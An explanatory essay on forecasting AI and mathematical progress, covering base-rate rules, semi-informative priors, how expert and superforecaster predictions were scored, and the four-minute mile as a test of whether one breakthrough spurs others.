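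At the start of 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for about 167 years, so the rule gives a 1/168, or 0.6%, chance that it will be resolved in the next year. This matches the hazard in AI Impacts' data only because the hypothesis happened to be about as old as the average wait of 169 years implied by the data's 117-year half-life. For a conjecture posed five years ago, the rule gives 1/6, or 17%, which is 28 times the hazard in the data. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly when success probably takes a long time and the record is short.

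### Years or effort?

The formula works with any unit, including research effort. If the effort spent on a problem doubles every year (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), each year's effort is about equal to everything spent before it, so m equals n and the chance of success next year is one half. More generally, if effort has long grown by a fraction g each year, the formula gives a chance of g/(1 + g).

A third way of counting falls between these two. It treats each 1% increase in total effort as one trial, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Davidson (2021) uses this method in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The table applies all three methods to the Riemann hypothesis at the start of 2026.

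| What the forecaster counts | Assumption | Chance of a proof in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | open for 167 years | 0.6% |
| Effort | yearly effort grows by 4.3% | 4% |
| Effort | yearly effort grows by 11.4% | 10% |
| Effort | yearly effort doubles | 50% |
| 1% increases in total effort | total grew by 2% a year, then doubles in 2026 | 17% |

The two growth rates come from Davidson. The US research workforce grew by 4.3% a year on average from 1930 to 2014, and the number of AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades.

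The argument for calendar years is that extra effort often repeats what has already failed. A hard conjecture may have to wait for a tool from another field, and putting ten times as many people on it won't necessarily bring that tool ten times sooner. Davidson cites evidence that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Calendar years are also easier to count, since nobody has a record of the hours spent on the Riemann hypothesis.

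But a calendar clock treats 2026 like 1866, although far more people, and now machines, can work on the problem. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution, and these figures don't measure effort on a particular conjecture, but they are hard to reconcile with treating every year alike. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* also argues that if the number of people interested in an event keeps doubling until it happens, half of them live during the last doubling, so a randomly chosen forecaster should expect the event fairly soon.

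The figure of one half assumes that total effort doubles in a year. AI effort may double every year without doubling the total, which includes more than a century and a half of human work. Suppose mathematicians have put in 1,000 units of effort and add 20 a year, while AI systems have put in 10 and double their total every year. Next year then adds 30 units to the existing 1,010, and the chance is 2.9%. If the conjecture is still open six years later, the chance for the seventh year is 27%. A forecaster who uses effort to estimate the date should therefore expect the chance to stay low for some time and then climb quickly.

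Percentage increases suit a problem whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest power of ten. Davidson argues for them because ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so each further step of similar importance takes more work than the last. They give a moderate answer in the table because even a sudden doubling adds only about 70 trials to the roughly 330 in the past.

None of these arguments is decisive, so it makes sense to give each clock a weight. With 80% on calendar years and 20% on doubling effort, the chance of a Riemann proof in 2026 is about 10%, nearly all of it from the effort clock. The weights should change as time passes. If three more years had gone by without a proof, the chance of that under the effort clock would have been only one in eight, and the clock's weight would have fallen from 20% to about 3%.

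### Starting from a better guess

Davidson studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. If the count starts in 1956, when AI research began as a field, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson argues that because the rule is too optimistic at the start, it will still be too optimistic after 64 years of failure.

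The remedy is to choose the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N, from evidence about similar projects. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v says how firmly the forecaster holds the starting guess. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. The forecaster also has to decide when to start counting and what counts as a trial. Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior*, because it uses some outside evidence but none about how close researchers are to the goal.

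Davidson took the starting chance from four *reference classes*, groups of past or possible events that resemble the one in question.

| Reference class | Starting chance per year | Davidson's view of its relevance to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | more than 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | most informative |
| High-impact technology that a field was trying to build in 2020 | less than 1/100, or less than 1/300 | weakly informative |
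| Technology that transformed work and society | less than 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

The last row has the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. Davidson's central choice was 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when counting calendar years. Counting 1% increases in researcher-years instead raises this to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computation used for the largest AI system raises it to 15%, partly because Davidson also considers starting that count much later. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%.

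The obvious reference class for the Riemann hypothesis is other conjectures. Starting from 1/170 with v = 1, the annual chance after 167 years of failure is 1/337, or 0.3%. This is half of AI Impacts' rate, because such a long failure suggests that the problem is harder than a typical conjecture. A forecaster who thinks conjectures differ little in difficulty would use a larger v. With v = 10, the chance is 0.54%.

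The starting guess matters most when the record is short. Adamczewski reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, about three each, and all failed. That count includes both the official run and the extra attempts. Laplace's rule gives each of the 56 a one-in-five chance on the next attempt, so it predicts that another round would settle about eleven. In the official run, the model settled two of the 68 conjectures. If the rule's starting guess is set to that rate, 1/34, it predicts one or two.

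A good starting guess also prevents absurd conclusions about whether success is possible at all. Under Laplace's rule, anything with a constant chance of happening will happen eventually. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses an alternative by the biologist Haldane that reserves some probability for a pattern that never breaks, here a conjecture that nobody ever settles. Suppose we reserve 10% for "never" and use Laplace's rule for the rest. After 167 years of failure, the probability of "never" rises to 95%, because Laplace's rule gives a conjecture that will eventually be settled a 50% chance of being settled in the first year. If that chance is 1/170 instead, the probability of "never" rises only to 18%.

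A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objects to the whole approach, arguing that the "first trial" of a research programme has no clear meaning, so a probability for it is useless. Davidson answers that the formula doesn't require belief in literal trials, because it amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort needed for success. When Davidson compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the two agreed to within a factor of two after a few decades. That is a fair defence of the formula, but the inputs remain uncertain, and Davidson concedes that reasonable people could choose a starting chance three times higher or lower.

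### Turning single events into a series

None of these methods uses evidence of how close a solution is, which partial results sometimes provide. In his first problem, from 1931, Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of n whole numbers must always be at least some fixed multiple of 2^n if every selection from the set has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) give a multiple of 0.5, and mathematicians had found sets that lowered it to about 0.22. Then GPT-6 Astra proved that the multiple can be as small as one likes, so the answer is no. The drop from 0.5 to 0.22 was progress toward that answer, but a forecaster could not have used it to estimate a date, because no particular value would have settled the question.

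A large set of open problems is more useful, because some get solved while others stay open. The set has to be fixed before the attempts begin. Adamczewski quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." An earlier project avoided this by running an AI system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then. The system resolved nine of them, or 2.5%. Those nine belonged to seven numbered problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

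Epoch AI sorts the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems into four tiers. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two teams have tried and failed to solve it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area, a "major advance" would interest people across a field such as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would be among the year's best results in all of mathematics. The first of these problems that AI solved was in the lowest tier, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. If solutions become common in one tier and then in the next, the time between the two dates gives a rough basis for estimating when the top tier will follow. The estimate is rough because the tiers rank how much a solution would matter, and an important problem can turn out to have an easy solution.

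Such a series also needs consistent rules for crediting solutions to humans or AI. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how easily these rules can change. On 11 August 2026 Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because the solvers could not separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions that AI did not produce alone but that probably would have failed without it, and relabelled several earlier solutions. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. A chart of AI successes could therefore rise that month even if no new problems were solved.

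The series may also stop short of 100%. Solving many of the problems means finding an object that may not exist, and Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of all the problems have no solution a computer could check. The share solved would then stop rising between 60% and 90%, however capable AI became, and a hazard rate estimated from the early successes would be too high for the remaining problems.

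With these cautions, a forecaster can measure the hazard directly from a set of problems by dividing the number solved by the total time the problems spent open. People and AI systems settled 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures within about three months, or about 15 problem-years, so the hazard was about 1.1 per problem per year. At AI Impacts' rate, the expected number of solutions in that time was 0.1. Bloom had chosen these problems for their difficulty, so an unusually easy list can't explain the gap. The new rate isn't a safe guide to the other 51, since the easiest were probably solved first. But it is strong evidence that by the autumn of 2026, forecasts based on how many years past conjectures took to solve were predicting solutions far too late.

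## Using human forecasts, and how accurate they have been

People can consider things that a trend line or a base rate leaves out, such as a flaw in a test, a shortage of chips or a model that a company is about to release. By late 2026, enough forecasts had come due to partly answer whether this makes human forecasts more accurate.

### Where the forecasts come from

The largest surveys go to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 of them in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse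 survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

The wording of the question can matter even more. In the 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the date was 2116 when the survey asked instead about the full automation of all occupations. People with settled views would have given closer dates to such similar questions.

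A tournament gives people longer to think and rewards them for being right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Eighty were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier contests, mostly on politics and economics, and 89 were experts. Participants refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

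Few people answered each XPT question, however, and only nine AI experts gave a date for "advanced AI". Even careful forecasters could be inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast was a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but a 3.8% chance that it would do so before 2070.

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement among them, and the rest to the uncertainty each expert states. A single expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the panel's uncertainty.

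Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast as news arrives. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander) explains that the site's own prediction gives more weight to people who have been right before. AI systems now forecast there too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

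*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027, with dated events and figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. Readers can check each figure, but the figures all depend on one story, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

### Scoring a probability and a range

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

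(p − o)².

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. XPT superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, are both very poor and fairly close. Their logarithmic scores, −3.8 and −2.5, are further apart because the experts had given the event almost four times the probability.

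One event can't show whether a forecaster is good, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Over many events, a grader can check *calibration*, which means checking, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

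A score for a range has to reward narrowness as well as being right. The *interval score* does this by adding a penalty to the width:

(u − l) + (2 / α) × miss.

The ends of the range are l and u, and α is the probability the forecaster gives to results outside it. The miss is the distance from the result to the nearer end, or zero if the result is inside the range. Lower scores are better. On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, the best score at the end of 2025 was 82%. An 80% range from 52% to 72% would have scored 20 + 10 × 10, or 120, while one from 40% to 90% would have scored 50. If the result had been 62%, the narrower range would have scored 20 and the wider one still 50.

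### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and four of those were about AI tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
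| MMLU (broad academic exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' success on other subjects didn't help them here. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

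Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, extending the current trend and assuming no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that even the medians beat the trend rule. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't show how well the trend rule would do on AI questions alone.

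Surveys of researchers have a more mixed record. Alexander graded two of them in 2023. In the first, from 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Of the predicted dates that Alexander could judge, six were too early and six too late. In the second, from 2022, researchers made new predictions for the same milestones. Nine were reached before the median predicted date and none after, and eight of those nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, although the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

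The count of nine early arrivals to no late ones partly reflects when the 2022 survey was graded. None of its median dates was earlier than 2024, so someone grading it in 2023 could find early arrivals but no late ones. The eight misses are stronger evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Alexander takes each to mean that the researchers saw less than a 10% chance of so early an arrival, so no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have come that soon.

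The 2016 survey also looked more accurate than it was because it was graded in 2023. Its median date for AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066, which nobody could yet show was wrong. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 has since shown that date to be about 40 years too late.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. OpenAI announced its o3 model before the end of 2024, while the survey was open. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, which exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

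Epoch AI compared all the answers with the results. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert, and OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks.

| Benchmark | Best score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
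| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change. The largest error was on Cybench, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting score of 35%. AI Digest found only later that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If we convert scores to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and add the gain that the forecasters expected to the correct starting score, their forecast becomes 71%, which removes almost half of the error.

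SWE-bench Verified is the only test on which forecasters predicted too high a score. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, citing analyses that put the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI later found enough faults to imply a ceiling of about 84%, which would put the median forecast above any score a model could legitimately reach.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than 40.

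In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Starting from 12 hours, METR's doubling time of 131 days gives a horizon of about 59 hours after ten months, and its doubling time of 89 days gives about 124 hours. Nobody can score the original forecast exactly, because METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons of that length.

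LEAP's panellists had more information, but their forecasts still seem to have been too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

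The panellists could have avoided this by extending the trend. If the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, a doubling time of 131 days would take it from 1.5 hours to 5.8 hours by the end of December. Even the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019 would take it to 3.7 hours, slightly more than any group's median forecast.

A similar miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, is weaker evidence. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five correct answers out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five right about one time in 20. Luck is therefore an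 unlikely explanation if only one model takes the test, but it is more plausible when many do.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) examined 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a LEAP panellist who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

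Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June, which may have contributed to this gap. If every problem it corrected or removed had been unsolvable before, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 58%. A model that scores 94% on the new version would then have scored about 55% on the old one, which is still far above Todd's forecast.

Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to solve a famous open problem. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. LEAP's experts did better, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Assuming a constant hazard, that is about 6% a year, so they thought an early solution was unlikely but possible. Todd had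 put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

### A scenario measured by its pace

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in their own scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June in the scenario. It actually reached $500 billion in October, so this change happened at about a third of the predicted pace. Across all the quantitative predictions, they estimated that events had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. A year of events in the scenario would take about eighteen and a half months at 65% and sixteen months at 75%.

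The grade depends on how they combine the predictions. The 65% is an average over categories, but the plain average of individual predictions was already 75% in February. The grade also depends on which curve they treat as the prediction. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was growing 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path, but 0.66 times as fast as the path in their published graph, which contained an error.

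Many readers considered the scenario extreme, and it did predict faster progress overall than occurred, but it underestimated revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion. For September 2026, the scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion that month, according to Todd.

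### What the errors have in common

After AI progress sped up in 2024, several forecasters predicted a pace between the old and the new. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its old pace, and that many of his own forecasts were halfway between the two. On the ECI, the old pace was 6.4 points a year and the new one 14.2. The midpoint is 10.3, a pace that neither trend supports. It is better to give each pace its own probability, so that the forecast has two likely outcomes instead of one unlikely outcome in between.

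Other forecasters misread the tests. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although on a steady trend it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Some AI Digest respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that Epoch AI considers possible. Many assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because it tests hacking skill.

Forecasters' ranges were often too narrow. The top of Cotra's range, 40 hours, required three doublings in about thirteen months, or one about every 130 days. METR's central estimate for models since 2023 is almost the same, so progress at the recent average pace would have reached the top of her range. Ranges were also too narrow when forecasters expected too much progress. In a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, results below the median forecast were more likely to fall below the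 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

The Metaculus data also suggest that forecasters make different errors about tests than about the wider world. Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions in 2019, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies. These errors cancelled out when Open Philanthropy pooled all the questions. However, some of the indicators had little to do with AI, such as a computing question about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run physical simulations.

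In 2023 it was fair to say that forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests and overestimated its economic use, but newer results only partly fit this pattern. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of this error, although tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. LEAP's panellists also underestimated the share of work tasks done with AI's help, forecasting 4% when the result was 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by 2026.

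### Forecasters who were right or too fast

Some forecasters have regularly predicted dates that were too early. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It says the misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and this happened after the year was up. Since the editors chose bold predictions and graded themselves, their hit rate can't be compared directly with a forecasting tournament's.

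Prominent people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of well-known predictions, had settled five of them by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The failures included the predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and by Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The tracker selects the most publicized predictions, so it is a poor guide to typical opinion.

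A few forecasts of fast progress were right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. By July 2026, the institute judged that AI had probably matched them on its own benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But correct forecasts are easy to pick out in hindsight, so a forecaster would need to know how Cowen's other predictions had turned out before relying on his judgement for the next question.

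### Why a few questions prove so little

Sarma and colleagues consider the shortage of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field. The shortage is worse than a count of questions suggests, because the answers are related. One strong model can raise the scores on RE-Bench, Cybench and FrontierMath together, and a forecaster who underestimates it will be wrong three times for one reason. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

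n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are worth about one and a half.

With so few questions, how one of them is resolved can change whether the forecasts look accurate. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in several areas. Epoch AI counted three of these questions as "yes", for which the median forecasts had been 60%, 65% and 30%. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. AI Digest had earlier planned to void the 30% question because OpenAI had redefined the category. Without that question, the average is 0.14, which would be a good score.

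The separate studies also overlap, because forecasters answered the XPT's benchmark questions, the AI Digest survey and LEAP's early waves before or during the same acceleration. The studies' agreement shows that many people missed the acceleration, but it is much weaker evidence about how well people will forecast after it.

### Combining judgement with a trend

A simple way to combine the two is a weighted average,

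combined forecast = w × trend + (1 − w) × judgement,

on a scale where progress is roughly steady, such as ECI points, the logarithm of a time horizon or the log-odds of a score. If the errors are independent, with typical sizes e for the trend and j for judgement, the best weight on the trend is

w = j² / (e² + j²).

When the errors in human forecasts are twice as large as the errors in extrapolating the trend, the trend gets four fifths of the weight in a combined forecast. For LEAP's question on time horizons, the trend gave 5.8 hours and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale with these weights gives 5.2 hours.

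However, human forecasters look at the same trend, so their errors are correlated with the errors from extrapolating it. If the correlation in this example is one half, the best weight on judgement drops to zero. A forecast that is just the trend plus noise adds no information, which may be one reason even the XPT's medians showed no advantage over extrapolation.

It is therefore sensible to start from the trend and depart from it only for reasons that the trend data don't contain, such as an outdated starting score, a ceiling caused by broken tasks, a finished but unreleased model or a coming shortage of chips. A feeling that the next milestone sounds hard is not enough. When several people offer forecasts based on such reasons, it makes sense to use the median forecast of those with good records. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 12.08 points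 per question, while the best ten trailed by 0.26.

For a distant milestone, judgement is most useful for estimating how likely the trend is to change. The table lists the dates already calculated for an ECI of 190, with probabilities added to illustrate how a forecaster might weigh the different slopes.

| ECI points a year after 9 June 2026 | Reaches 190 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 28.4 | June 2027 | 10% |
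| 20 | November 2027 | 20% |
| 14.2 | end of May 2028 | 45% |
| 10 | March 2029 | 20% |
| 6.4 | October 2030 | 5% |

The middle date is unchanged, but there is now a 30% chance of reaching 190 by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance of not reaching it until 2029 or later. The interval around the September line left only about a 5% chance for dates after November 2028. A critic can dispute any of these probabilities and replace it without discarding the rest of the calculation.

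### The case against a fixed correction

A correction based on forecasters' errors on one test can make their forecasts on other tests less accurate. The XPT, LEAP and Todd all underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is an argument for moving every new forecast forward by a fixed amount. But in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for Cybench was too low by 1.03 on the log-odds scale, and adding that amount to the other three percentage forecasts would have raised SWE-bench Verified from 88% to 95%, FrontierMath from 40% to 65% and OSWorld from 60% to 81%. Only the OSWorld forecast would have improved, and the total error on the three tests would have more than doubled, from about 20 percentage points to 47.

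Averaging the errors first doesn't solve the problem. The median was too low by an average of 0.27 across the four tests, but the standard error is 0.34 even if we treat the tests as independent, so we can't distinguish this from no bias.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd reports correcting both main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. LEAP's experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society between summer 2025 and spring 2026. A trend line fitted to recent models already includes the faster pace, so adding a correction for past underestimates would count the same acceleration twice.

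Correcting a group's forecasts for bias makes sense when the same group has answered many questions of the same kind and the bias has persisted after its members learned of it. Until then, a forecaster who distrusts a group's slow forecast can use the trend instead. For LEAP, that would have raised the time-horizon forecast from 3.4 hours to 5.8 hours without assuming anything about how wrong experts usually are.

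## Testing whether one breakthrough brings on others

A forecaster who extends each developer's trend separately assumes that one developer's success doesn't affect how soon the others succeed. People who doubt this assumption often point to the four-minute mile.

### The four-minute mile

On 6 May 1954 Roger Bannister, a British medical student, ran a mile in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds. In the popular story, everyone had thought it impossible to run a mile in under four minutes, and Bannister's success freed other runners from a mental barrier. Ten years later, Time's *Track & Field* called the barrier "only mental after all". Science of Running (2017), a website about athletics training, notes that some inspirational sites claim 24 more runners broke four minutes within a year of Bannister's run.

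John Landy of Australia was the only other man to break four minutes in 1954, running 3:58.0 in Finland 46 days after Bannister. Three more men did so in 1955, all in one London race on 28 May. László Tábori ran 3:59.0, and Brian Hewson and Chris Chataway both ran 3:59.8, according to RunBlogRun. The later counts in the table come from Science of Running, Time, The Press' *Four-Minute Milers* (1956) and the medical publisher BMJ Group, which reported a study of how long sub-four-minute milers live.

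| Date | Men who had broken four minutes |
|---|---|
| 6 May 1954 | 1 |
| 6 May 1955 | 2 |
| 28 May 1955 | 5 |
| June 1956 | 8 |
| about November 1956 | 10 |
| May 1964 | 44 |
| 1974 | 200 |
| June 2022 | 1,759 |

After Bannister's run, about 3.6 new men a year broke four minutes for the mile in the first two and a half years, 4.5 a year from then until 1964, and almost 16 a year over the next decade. If many runners had already been fit enough and only needed someone to go first, most of them should have followed quickly, and the rate should then have dropped.

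The wait before 1954 also has an ordinary explanation, which is that war and bans kept leading milers from racing. Gunder Hägg of Sweden ran 4:01.4 in July 1945, and nobody beat that time for almost nine years. Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, so Hägg and his rival Arne Andersson could keep racing while many runners elsewhere went to fight. Phillips's *Tomorrow's Paavo Nurmi. Today's Lone Leader. Yesterday's Four-minute Hopes* describes the Americans who might have challenged them, including Leslie MacMitchell, who joined the navy in 1942. The New York Times had called him "the man who is going to run the mile in four minutes", so not everyone thought it impossible. In 1946 only 15 men in the world ran a mile in 4:16.0 or better, and athletics officials banned Hägg and Andersson that year for accepting money.

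Bannister's sub-four-minute mile seems late compared with the longer trend. The first official world record, in 1913, was 4:14.4, and by 1945 runners had lowered it by 13 seconds, or 0.4 seconds a year. At that pace the record would have fallen below four minutes around the start of 1949 and reached 3:57.8 by May 1954. Herb Elliott's 3:54.5 in 1958 was about a second and a half ahead of this trend, but by 1975 the record was back within 0.2 seconds of it. The rapid progress after Bannister therefore looks like runners catching up after the war.

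Progress at other distances stalled and resumed at about the same time. The 800-metre record set in 1939 stood until 1955. After Hägg became the first man to run 5,000 metres in under 14 minutes, there was no rush of runners following him under that barrier, and nobody beat his time for 12 years. Runners then took more than 20 seconds off the record between 1954 and 1957.

Science of Running also compares the mile with the 1,500 metres, a slightly shorter race with no famous barrier. If fear of the number four had held milers back, they should have run 1,500-metre times good enough for a sub-four-minute mile before 1954. But their best was 3:43.0, which converts to a 4:00.8 mile using the usual factor of 1.08. This result is sensitive to the factor, since 1.076 would put the same performance just under four minutes. Whatever the factor, the 1,500-metre record also did not improve from 1944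 to 1954, which is evidence against a special barrier at the mile.

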